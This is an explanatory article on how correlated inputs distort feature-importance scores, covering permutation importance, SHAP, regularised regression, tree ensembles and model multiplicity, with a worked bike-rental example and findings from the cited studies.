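# How correlated input features distort feature-importance explanations

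## What feature-importance scores claim, and what correlated inputs are

Feature-importance methods score how much each input of a predictive model matters. Scientists have tried to understand crop yields, personality traits and seasonal rainfall by looking at what a model relies on (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022, *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*).

Feature-importance scores are easy to interpret when each input carries information that no other input has, but this is rarely the case. Christoph Molnar, who wrote the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls correlated inputs the rule rather than the exception. For example, temperature is correlated with season in bike rentals, income with age in credit scoring, and one marker of inflammation with another in a blood test. When two inputs are correlated, the score of one depends on how the method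 handles the other, and the common methods handle it quite differently.

### Models, inputs and error

A predictive model is a function that takes a row of values and returns a prediction. Each column is an input (most of the literature says "feature"). A training algorithm chooses the function by fitting it to past rows with known outcomes. The modeller then tests it on rows not used in the fitting.

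The chapter *Data and Models* in Molnar's textbook describes 728 days of rentals from Capital Bikeshare, a bike-rental company in Washington, D.C. The inputs are the season, whether the day is a holiday, whether it is a workday, the weather, temperature, humidity, wind speed, and the number of bikes rented two days before. The outcome is the day's rental count.

Testing a model requires an error measure, which turns the gap between prediction and outcome into a penalty. The mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps over the test rows, and its square root is in units of bikes. By this measure, the best model in the chapter, a support vector machine, was off by 852 bikes a day, and a single decision tree by 1,056. Averaging the absolute errors gives lower figures for the same models, 628 and 794, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

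An importance score can describe the whole model or one prediction. A global score is one number for how much an input, such as humidity, matters across all days. Local scores explain the prediction for a single day. If the model predicts 5,000 bikes and the average is 4,500, local scores divide the extra 500 among that day's inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result as a list of numbers, one per input, that distributes credit or blame for the prediction. Each number is called an attribution. Attributions only have meaning relative to a reference, here the average day, and change if a different reference is used.

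Three methods are common. Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when the analyst shuffles one column without changing the model. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) traces this method to a 2001 paper by Leo Breiman. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple weighted model to the original model's outputs on altered inputs. SHAP credits a prediction to the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that gives each player its average added contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.

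In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) class permutation importance as global and LIME and SHAP as local. Permutation importance also requires the true outcomes, because it is calculated from prediction error, while LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs. Analysts often average the size of SHAP values over many rows and present the result as a global score, but this average doesn't measure how accurate the predictions were.

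*xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package for computing global scores, notes that even these scores, when computed from one trained model, reflect only that model's behaviour on the test set used. Retraining the model may change the scores.

### Use, information and cause

The sentence "temperature is the most important input" could mean that the model's formula depends heavily on the temperature column, that knowing the temperature helps a lot in predicting bike rentals, or that warm weather makes people rent bikes. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

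Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give an example of this confusion in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. They fit a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to 731 days of the bike data and compute two global scores: permutation importance, and the rise in error after refitting the model without an input. Both scores rank temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records in the top six, but in different orders. Both scores are computed correctly, but they measure different things. Users seem to get little help in choosing between methods. In a study that Ewald and colleagues cite, practitioners chose mostly on superficial grounds, such as how recent a method was or whether its output matched their intuition.

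Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, pin the meanings down by defining what it takes for an input *not* to matter.

If importance means use by the model, an input does not matter when the model's formula can be written without it. Changing that input never changes the output, whatever values the other inputs take. This definition does not depend on data, and it covers every possible combination of input values, including those that never occur in reality.

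A score for how much information an input carries compares the lowest error that models of a given kind can reach with the input to the lowest they can reach without it. The result depends on which other inputs the models have. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with several biomarkers, who may want to know which ones are associated with the disease at all, or whether one is worth measuring when the results for the rest are already in. Suppose the outcome equals some input x₁, and x₂ is a copy of x₁ with a little noise. Then x₂ predicts the outcome very well on its own but adds nothing once x₁ is known. The reverse can also happen. If the outcome is 1 when two fair coin flips differ and 0 when they match, neither flip helps predict it alone, but the two together determine it. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single score can give insight into both kinds of association.

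For cause, an input matters if setting it to a different value in the world would change the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues fit a line to the grades of Portuguese school students, on a scale from 0 to 20:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The model predicts a maths grade 0.77 points higher for a student who scores one point better in Portuguese. This does not show that extra Portuguese lessons would raise anyone's maths grade. Freiesleben and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, this sort of analysis reveals only associations.

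SHAP and permutation importance can easily give different results for the same model. Molnar and colleagues generated 20 columns of random numbers and a random outcome unrelated to any of them, then trained a standard boosted-tree model on a small sample. The model overfitted, picking up accidental patterns. SHAP assigned importance to every column the model used, while permutation importance on fresh test data was about zero for all 20. Both results were correct, because the model used the columns even though they didn't help predict the outcome.

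An informative input can also be missing from the formula. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. Knowing a person's body mass index could still help someone guess the model's output, because it is correlated with inputs in the formula. A real cause, meanwhile, can add no information beyond the other inputs. If season affected rentals only through temperature, a model that already used temperature would gain nothing from season, though season would still be a cause of the rentals.

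### Correlation, dependence and exact dependence

Two inputs are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other, so that P(x, z) = P(x)·P(z) for every pair of values. Otherwise, they are dependent. Writers on feature importance, including Molnar, often use "correlated" to mean any kind of dependence, and it has that meaning here.

The correlation coefficient is a narrower measure, from −1 to 1, of how closely the points follow a straight line. In the bike data, temperature has a coefficient of 0.60 with the rental count of two days before and 0.13 with humidity. A strong relation can have a coefficient of zero if it isn't linear. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and z is x². Then x determines z completely, but z is the same at −1 and 1, so the best-fitting line is flat and the coefficient is zero. Raskutti and colleagues make the same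 point with a normally distributed x.

A correlation can also mislead when it is calculated across mixed groups. *Data and Models* includes body measurements of 333 penguins from three species. Across all the penguins, body mass and bill depth have a correlation coefficient of −0.47, but within each species the correlation is positive.

Mutual information is a more general measure. It is the average of log[P(x, z) / (P(x)·P(z))] over all pairs of values that occur, with each pair weighted by its probability. It is zero only when the two inputs are independent, so it detects relations of any shape, and it also works for unordered labels such as "Misty". In the penguin data, a version scaled to lie between 0 and 1 is about the same for body mass and bill depth as for body mass and flipper length, although the second pair has a much stronger correlation coefficient (0.87).

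Checking inputs two at a time can still miss dependence among three or more. If a model's inputs were the two coins from the earlier example and the column recording whether they differ, every pair of columns would be independent and every pairwise measure would be zero, even though any two columns determine the third.

That is a case of exact dependence, where some inputs fully determine another. Calendar columns are a common example. A date determines its month, and a month determines its season if seasons start on the first of a month. The reverse need not hold, since "summer" could mean any of three months. Exact dependence makes some combinations of values impossible, while ordinary correlation only makes them rare. For a northern city, no real row can have January in one column and "summer" in the next, but the model will still return a prediction for such a row.

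### A bike-rental model with the same fact in three columns

A very small model is enough to show the difficulty exactly. It has four inputs. Season (s), month (m) and date (d) each carry a single fact, whether the day lies in the warm half of the year: 1 if it does, 0 if it does not. Each is 1 with probability 1/2, and on every real day all three are equal. Real calendar columns hold more than this. The fourth input, r, is 1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, also with probability 1/2, independently of the calendar. The model is

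rentals = 100 + 100(a·s + b·m + c·d) + 40·r, with a + b + c = 1.

Suppose actual rentals follow the same pattern without noise, with 100 bikes rented on a cold, wet day, 100 more if the day is warm, and 40 more if it is dry.

The weights a, b and c divide the warm-season effect among the three calendar columns. On a real day, the columns all have the same value, w. Since the weights sum to 1, a·s + b·m + c·d = (a + b + c)·w = w, and the prediction is 100 + 100w + 40r. Every choice of weights that sums to 1, including those with negative weights, therefore gives the same prediction on every real day, and in this example that prediction is always correct.

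| Weights (a, b, c) | Cold, wet | Cold, dry | Warm, wet | Warm, dry | Impossible row: s = 1, m = d = 0, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 100 | 140 | 200 | 240 | 200 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 100 | 140 | 200 | 240 | 100 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 100 | 140 | 200 | 240 | 133 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 100 | 140 | 200 | 240 | 300 |

Four columns of zeros and ones allow 16 different rows, but only four ever occur. The models differ only on the 12 impossible rows, so no amount of real data could show that one is more accurate than another. The training algorithm therefore determines which set of weights results.

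The general name for this situation is model multiplicity. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that many models may fit the same data almost equally well, and that one analyst's model may then rely on entirely different inputs from another's. When some inputs are exact copies of each other, models that rely on different copies can fit exactly equally well.

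The formula uses month if the weight b is not zero, but the information month provides does not depend on the weights. With no inputs, the best guess for any day is the average, 170 bikes, which has a mean squared error of 2,900. Knowing any one of month, season or date cuts that error to 400, and adding the other two does not reduce it further. Dry day is independent of the other inputs, so it lowers the error by 400 whether it is added before or after the calendar columns.

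The weights do not measure causal effects. Entering "warm" in the season column for a January morning changes the prediction by 100·a but does not change how many bikes people rent.

A local score is ambiguous in the same way. On a warm dry day the prediction is 240, which is 70 above average. Dry weather accounts for 20 of the 70, because it adds 40 to the prediction and half of all days are dry. The other 50 comes from the warm half of the year, and the record of real days doesn't determine how to divide it among season, month and date.

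## How a fitted model divides a shared signal among correlated inputs

In the bike-rental model, real data determine only the sum of the three calendar weights. The training algorithm determines how that sum is divided among them, and different algorithms divide it very differently. Some of the distortion in importance scores is therefore already in the model before anyone applies an explanation method.

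### Linear models

Least squares finds the weights with the lowest mean squared error on the training rows. When inputs are exact copies of each other, infinitely many sets of weights reach that minimum, so the software determines which set is returned. The standard routine in R drops the later copies, while the one in NumPy splits the weight evenly among them.

When two inputs are near-copies, one division of the weight fits best, but it is unstable. Suppose an analyst leaves out the date column and trains on 800 days, and clerical errors make the season column disagree with the month column on 8 of them, four in each direction. Suppose rentals also now vary randomly around the pattern, with a standard deviation of 60 bikes. The 792 days on which the columns agree determine the sum of the two weights, but only the other 8 determine how that sum is divided. If a street festival adds 300 rentals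 on one of those 8 days, about 38 bikes' worth of weight moves from one column to the other.

The usual measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of an input's variance that the other inputs can predict. Here R² is 0.96 and the factor is about 25, so the standard error of season's weight is about five times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated (21 bikes instead of 4). The sum of the two weights still has a standard error of only about 4 bikes, so the predictions stay good.

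Ridge regression splits a signal evenly among copies of a feature because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights. For three copies whose weights sum to 1, the sum of squares is smallest at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), where it is ⅓, compared with 1 for (1, 0, 0) and 5 for (2, −1, 0).

The lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights instead. The absolute values add up to 1 for every split without negative weights, so the penalty rules out (2, −1, 0) but is the same for (1, 0, 0) and an even split. Kempe and Rosenberg (2019), in lecture notes for a machine-learning course, describe the lasso's division among identical inputs as arbitrary. In practice it usually keeps only one. A common lasso algorithm updates one weight at a time, starting from zero, so the first copy takes the whole signal and leaves nothing for the rest. Whether season or month looks important then depends on which column comes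 first in the table. With near-copies, it can depend on small chance variations in the data. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, which covers data with very many correlated genetic markers, warns that the lasso will arbitrarily select one and leave out the others.

The units of the inputs also affect how the weight is divided. Kempe and Rosenberg consider an input that is exactly twice another. Ridge gives the larger input twice the weight, so it carries four fifths of the signal, and the lasso gives it all the weight. A model with temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit would therefore favour the Fahrenheit column, unless the analyst first put both on the same scale. Zou and Hastie's elastic net combines the ridge and lasso penalties, so exact copies on the same scale share the weight evenly and irrelevant inputs can still drop out of the model.

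### Forests and boosted trees

A decision tree splits the rows on one input at a time, choosing at each step the input and cut-off that reduce the error most. A common importance score for trees adds up the error reductions from each input's splits. When two inputs are identical, splitting on either reduces the error equally, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

A random forest trains many trees independently on random samples of the rows, and usually offers each split only a random subset of the inputs. If season isn't in that subset, the tree can use month to make the same split. According to the documentation of XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, about half of a forest's trees will use each of two perfectly correlated inputs, which dilutes the importance of the information they share.

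In the bike-rental example, splitting on the warm half of the year lowers the mean squared error by 2,500, and splitting on dry weather lowers it by 400. A forest would divide the 2,500 reduction among season, month and date, giving each about 833. If seven features carried the same calendar information, each would get about 357, and dry weather would rank first even though it accounts for only about a seventh of the total reduction.

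Forests can also inflate the importance of correlated inputs. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) considers four inputs that each have a coefficient of 2, where the first two are highly positively correlated. Since 2x₁ + 2x₂ is then nearly the same as 4x₁, a single split on x₁ captures almost twice the effect that a split on an independent input would, so the forest tends to choose x₁ and x₂ for the early splits. If the two were negatively correlated, their effects would partly cancel and the forest would understate the importance of both. Each correlated input here has its own effect, unlike season, month and date in the calendar case, which share one.

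Gradient boosting trains its trees in sequence, each on the errors left by the earlier trees. According to the XGBoost documentation, once the model has learned the signal from one of two identical inputs, later trees gain little by using that signal again, so all the importance goes to the first input, although real cases are not always this simple. In the documentation's worked example, on 84 arthritis patients, the inputs include age and a version of age rounded to the nearest decade. Age gets 62% of the importance, and the three highest-scoring decade columns get about 4% between them. Some of that gap may exist because age is more informative, since exact ages allow finer cut-offs than decades do.

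Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) that an early choice between correlated inputs reinforces itself. The first tree to split on an input removes part of the shared signal. This makes all the correlated inputs less useful to later trees, but the first one keeps a slight advantage that accumulates over many trees. They tested this on simulated data with 50 inputs in ten correlated groups, by measuring how similarly repeated runs ranked the inputs by SHAP (1 means identical rankings). At a correlation of 0.9 within groups, the best of 30 tuned models scored 0.958, a single model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, and averages over independently trained models scored about 0.977. The very large model was already the least stable when the inputs were uncorrelated, at 0.955, so correlation explains only part of its instability.

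The differences were much larger on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, where 21 pairs of inputs have correlations above 0.9. The best single boosted model scored 0.376, and a random forest scored 0.922.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the importance of the first-chosen input and that of another input in its group, where ρ is their correlation. They reason that once a model has used one of two normally distributed inputs, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's variance is new. They assume that this fraction governs how often later trees split on each input, that importance is proportional to the number of splits, and that each tree extracts all the signal in the input it uses. For two inputs, the formula is the same as the variance inflation factor, although that factor describes uncertainty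 rather than uneven credit.

They also measured the ratio of split counts in boosted models with 100 trees:

| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the formula is too high by a factor of about four to eight, mainly because it assumes that a tree extracts all the signal. A single split only sorts values into high and low, which captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed input. Replacing ρ² with 0.6ρ² gives a ratio of 2.18 at that correlation, close to the measured value for one-split trees. The correction doesn't work for the deepest trees, where the ratio is above 2 even at weak correlation. Caraker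 and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction, which seems to overstate its accuracy at high correlation. The formula does correctly predict that boosting favours one input over its near-copies.

### Model multiplicity

All of these algorithms can reach about the same accuracy on the same data while using the inputs differently. This is called model multiplicity, and an older name for it is the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts that the older name comes from Breiman, who wrote of "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error.

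*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term "Rashomon effect" covers several things: there may be many near-best models, those models may make different predictions for the same row, or they may make the same prediction while relying on different inputs. The study trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time, and found that having more near-best models did not necessarily mean more disagreement about predictions or inputs. On tabular data, changing the random starting weights generally led to the least agreement about which inputs mattered most.

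Some researchers therefore treat importance as a range over all the good models, an approach that *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reviews. For the bike-rental model, this range is accurate but unhelpful, because the weight on month can be any number as long as the other two weights make up the difference. If the analyst allows only weights of zero or more, the range shrinks to between 0 and 1, which still allows a model to ignore month entirely or to use it and ignore the other two inputs.

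### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

*The Attribution Impossibility* states this as a theorem about rankings. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts input j above input k whenever j has the higher importance score in that model. It is stable if it stays the same whichever of the good models the analyst trained. It is complete if it has no ties.

For the proof, suppose two good models exist, one that scores month above season and another that scores season above month. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say month. If the ranking is also stable, it must put month first for both models. But the second model scores season higher, so the ranking isn't faithful to it. If the ranking puts season first instead, it isn't faithful to the first model.

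The main claim is the premise that two such models exist, which Caraker and colleagues argue for by symmetry. Given any good model that scores month above season, one can swap the two columns wherever they appear in its formula. If month and season play interchangeable roles in the data, the swapped model has exactly the same error and the opposite ranking. In the bike-rental example, swapping turns the weights (0, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 0).

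The theorem therefore applies only when correlated inputs are also about equally useful. Otherwise, good models will agree on which ranks higher. In the breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and they swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and they swapped in only 2%. On 32,581 Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs and no instability. They write in their abstract that ranking collinear pairs "reduces to a coin flip", which is true of interchangeable inputs but too strong for correlated inputs in general.

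### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 71 of the datasets, at least one pair of inputs had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 (68%), at least one such pair had an unstable order, meaning that more than 10% of the models ranked the two inputs in the opposite order from the majority. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for the rest.

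The 68% is the share of datasets, not of rankings, with at least one unstable pair of features, so wide datasets are more likely to qualify because they have more pairs. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound, because a sample of 20 models will often miss a pair that is reversed in exactly 10% of models, the threshold for instability. But the survey can also count a pair as unstable when its true reversal rate is below the threshold. They calculate that a pair that only 5% of models would reverse has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs is likely to be counted as unstable by mistake. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common, but weaker evidence for the exact percentage.

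The seed matters only if training uses randomness. The models in the survey each used random samples of the rows and columns. When Caraker and colleagues turned this sampling off, all 50 of their models for the breast cancer data gave identical rankings. But new data can have the same effect as a new seed. Training on different random subsets of the rows, with everything else fixed, made 45 pairs unstable, compared with 67 when only the seed changed.

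On the same data, 87% of all pairs of inputs were unstable across 20 neural networks, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Most of the networks' instability came from differences between the networks rather than from the SHAP calculation, which is approximate for networks. When Caraker and colleagues repeated the calculation on one fixed network, only 11% of pairs were unstable.

Their main example is a lender whose model uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio. In their hypothetical, the model is retrained 20 times, and SHAP reports income as the top driver about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. Lenders in the United States must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal, so the stated reason could depend on the random seed. But when they simulated such data, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two inputs, the order changed only 8% of the time. Income never changed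 places with credit score, even though those two had a correlation of 0.98.

A second simulation used five correlated income inputs, such as salary and bonus, and 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason given for refusal would have depended on which model the lender used.

Each of these explanations can be correct about the model it came from. If the lender's model relies on salary, then "salary" is a correct explanation of that model. But the explanation may not hold for another model trained on the same data, and it isn't good evidence that salary carries information that bonus lacks.

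### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose training 25 or more models independently and averaging each input's SHAP importance across them. If the weight falls at random among near-copies in each model, averaging evens out their importance. In the bike-rental example, a third of the models might put all the weight on season, a third on month and a third on date, so each input would average a third of the weight. This makes the ranking stable but incomplete, since interchangeable inputs end up tied.

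Caraker and colleagues' full method, DASH, deliberately varies the training settings and selects models that use different inputs. These steps may not be necessary. In their simulations with linear effects, retraining with new seeds and averaging gave equally stable rankings. DASH did better on the breast cancer data, with a stability of 0.925 against 0.862.

The averages for two interchangeable inputs will almost always differ a little, and which one is higher is still random. The analyst therefore has to compare the gap with its standard error and declare a tie when the gap is too small to trust. For pairs that are nearly but not quite equal, 25 models may be far too few. The order of "worst perimeter" and "worst area" still changed in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. It never changed between averages of 50, probably because Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models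 for this test and so averaged the same ones each time. Their formula suggests that about 120 models would be needed to reduce the rate to 5%.

Averaging also changes what the score describes. An average over 25 models describes what the training procedure tends to learn from the data, which is useful to a scientist asking which measurements carry information about a disease. But a lender explaining a refusal made that decision with one model. If that model used salary and ignored bonus, splitting the importance evenly between them misdescribes how it reached the refusal. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and recommend reporting the single model's scores with a warning when the question is about one deployed model. They also suggest reporting one total for each correlated group, and claim that switching to conditional SHAP would not remove the instability when the inputs have equal causal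 effects.

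## Permutation importance: shuffling one column at a time

Permutation importance scores a trained model without retraining it, so the scores reflect how training divided a shared signal among correlated columns. Shuffling only one of those columns adds a second distortion, because it can create rows that could never exist, and the score depends on the model's predictions for them.

### The algorithm

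Breiman introduced the method in *Random Forests* (2001) to show which inputs a random forest relies on. The general version works for any model:

1. Compute the model's error on rows with known outcomes, preferably rows not used in training.
2. Shuffle the values of one column among the rows, leaving the other columns and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered rows and compute the error again.
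4. Subtract the first error from the second. The difference is the column's importance.
5. Restore the column and move on to the next one.

A single shuffle can give an unusually high or low result, so analysts usually average over several. Shuffling keeps the column's values, and therefore its mean and spread, but breaks its connection with the outcome. It also breaks the column's connection with the other inputs, as Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) point out in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*.

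Breiman's original version tested each tree on the rows left out of its random training sample, so it needed no separate test set. It measured an input's importance as the percentage rise in misclassified rows after shuffling that input. Fisher and colleagues define the score for any model and use a ratio, so a score of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. The difference in error works better here because the bike-rental model makes no errors on real days, and the ratio would divide by zero.

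Breiman already noticed that correlated inputs could make importance scores misleading. In a diabetes dataset, input 2 had the highest importance and input 8 the second highest. A forest using only input 2 misclassified 29.7% of cases. Adding input 8 reduced this only to 29.4%, while adding input 6 instead, which ranked third, reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman argued that input 8 scored well but added little to a model that already had input 2 because the two inputs carried some of the same information.

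### The score of a linear model

For a linear model, the score has an exact formula. Suppose the model adds β·x to its prediction, and shuffling replaces x with x′, the value from a random row. The prediction changes by β(x′ − x). If e is the original error on that row, the new error is e − β(x′ − x), and its square is

e² − 2eβ(x′ − x) + β²(x′ − x)².

The average of the first term is the original mean squared error, which the algorithm subtracts. The middle term averages to zero if the model's errors are uncorrelated with the input, as they always are on the training rows of a least-squares fit. In the last term, x and x′ are independent draws from the same column, so the average of (x′ − x)² is twice the column's variance. This leaves

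score = 2β²Var(x).

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves this for least squares. Gregorutti and colleagues extend it to additive models, which sum a separate function of each input. In these models, an input's score is twice the variance of its function. Neither formula includes the correlation between inputs, so in an additive model correlation can affect the score only through the weights learned in training.

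Each column in the bike-rental example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. If a model puts the full weight of 100 on season, season scores 2 × 100² × ¼ = 5,000. A direct calculation gives the same score, because shuffling gives half of the days the wrong season and the prediction for each of those days is off by 100. Dry weather has a weight of 40 and scores 800.

| Weights (a, b, c) | Season | Month | Date | Dry day | All three calendar columns together |
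|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 5,000 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 800 | 5,000 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 556 | 556 | 556 | 800 | 5,000 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 800 | 5,000 |

In the last column, the analyst moves each day's three calendar values as a block, so every altered row is still possible. The resulting joint score is the same for all four models. The individual scores correctly describe how each model's formula uses the columns, but they don't measure how much information a column carries.

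### Dilution among copies

When k copies share a weight β equally, each has a weight of β/k and a score of 2(β/k)²Var(x), which is 1/k² of the joint score. Their scores add up to only 1/k of the joint score. In the bike-rental example, each copy would score 1,250 with two copies, 556 with three, and 102 with seven. Dry weather ranks first once there are three copies, whereas it took seven with the score based on a forest's splits. An analyst who then deleted the lowest-ranked columns would delete the calendar, which accounts for 86% of the variation in rentals.

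Altmann gives a medical example in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*. A forest that predicts heart attacks may rank yesterday's body weight as the most important feature, but if the analyst adds today's weight as a column, the two share the importance.

The square in 1/k² comes from the squared error. With the mean absolute error, season would score 50 on its own and 16.7 as one of three equal copies, a third rather than a ninth. Dry weather would score 20 and still rank first. Bladen and colleagues take the square root of the permutation score, which makes it proportional to the weight. This also reduces the dilution to 1/k but can't change the ranking.

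For forests, the amount of dilution also depends on the software. Some programs shuffle the column separately for each tree and average the trees' scores, which is how Gregorutti and colleagues define the measure. Suppose each tree uses only one of the three calendar columns, and each column is used by a third of the trees. Shuffling season then adds 5,000 to the error of the trees that use it and nothing to the rest, so the average increase is 1,667. A program that scores the forest's combined prediction gives 556, because the other two thirds of the trees are unaffected and keep the combined prediction closer to the truth. For the same forest, season therefore ranks above dry weather under the first method and below it under the second.

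Inputs that are correlated without being copies suffer a milder version of this. Gregorutti and colleagues consider p inputs with a variance of 1, where every pair has correlation c and every input has correlation τ with the outcome. For normally distributed data, each input scores

2(τ / (1 − c + pc))².

With two inputs and τ = 0.7, the score is 0.98 when they are uncorrelated, 0.44 when c is 0.5, and close to 0.25 when they are nearly identical, consistent with the 1/k² rule. With ten inputs and c = 0.5, the score is 0.03. Gregorutti and colleagues trained forests of 1,000 trees on simulated data with up to 62 correlated inputs, and the scores matched the formula.

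Gregorutti and colleagues also show how this can mislead someone choosing inputs. In their example, two inputs each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent inputs each have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. By the formula, the correlated inputs score 0.27 each and the independent ones 0.72 each, despite the correlated inputs' higher covariance with the outcome. If the analyst removes one of the correlated inputs and retrains the model, the other scores 0.98 and ranks first. They therefore recommend recomputing the scores after every removal instead of deleting inputs from the bottom of a single ranking.

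### Impossible rows

Shuffling season in the bike-rental data gives half the days a season that contradicts their month. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status would test a model that also uses gender on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions that shuffling can also produce retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

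When one input is calculated from others, shuffling any of them makes almost every row impossible. In *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), for example, the light density of a telescope image is the logarithm of the total light divided by the image's width times its length. If any one of these four columns is shuffled, the values in almost every row no longer satisfy that formula.

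With ordinary correlation, such rows are rare in the real data but common after shuffling. If two normally distributed inputs each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they differ by less than 0.88 in 95% of real rows. After one column is shuffled, they differ by more than that in just over half of the rows.

An accurate model can return anything at all for these rows. To see the effect on the scores, drop the date column and the dry-day term from the bike-rental example, and compare two models:

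- the sum model, 100 + 50s + 50m
- the product model, 100 + 100·s·m

On real days s and m are equal, so both models predict 100 on cold days and 200 on warm ones. They differ only when season and month disagree. Let p be the prediction when season is "warm" and month is "cold", and q the prediction when season is "cold" and month is "warm". Shuffling season turns a quarter of the rows into cold days with prediction p, where the right answer is 100, and another quarter into warm days with prediction q, where the right answer is 200. So

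season's score = ¼(p − 100)² + ¼(q − 200)².

Month's score is the same with p and q exchanged.

| Model | p | q | Season's score | Month's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 100s | 200 | 100 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Sum: 100 + 50s + 50m | 150 | 150 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Product: 100 + 100·s·m | 100 | 100 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| A model that returns 500 when s and m disagree | 500 | 500 | 62,500 | 62,500 |

The product model scores twice as high as the sum model on both inputs, although the two models can't be distinguished on any real day. In the last row, each score is more than 12 times the joint score of 5,000, and nothing in the training data rules out such a gap.

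*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) states that permutation importance requires support positivity, which means that the shuffled rows could occur in the real data. Otherwise, a model with the lowest possible error on real rows may have a high error on shuffled ones, and more training data won't necessarily fix this.

### Inflated scores in forests and networks

A model extrapolates when it makes predictions for inputs unlike its training data. Hooker and Mentch show how extrapolation can make an irrelevant input look important. They generated 200 points in which the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise. Another input, x₂, had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, so the points lay along the diagonal of a square and left two corners almost empty.

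A tree divides the whole square into regions and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each. Since x₁ and x₂ are nearly interchangeable along the diagonal, some splits use x₂. The region that covers the corner with high x₁ and low x₂ may therefore contain training points from the low end of the diagonal in one tree and from the high end in another. The forest averages its trees' predictions, so its prediction in that corner depends on both inputs. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into the empty corners, where their predictions change, so x₂ appears to matter.

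Hooker and Mentch's main simulation had ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. Five had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only x₁ and x₂, which both had a coefficient of 1, were ever correlated. They trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 rows, and averaged the rankings over 50 repetitions. When x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated, all three ranked the inputs correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above the other three inputs with a coefficient of 1, and often above the one with 1.2. The linear models still ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch published an expanded version of the paper with Zhou in 2021.

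More data removed the inflation only when the correlation was weak. In a second version, x₁ and x₂ each had a coefficient of 0.8, so their average rank should have been 4, with rank 1 the least important input. At high correlation, the average rank fell as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 rows, but it never dropped below 5.

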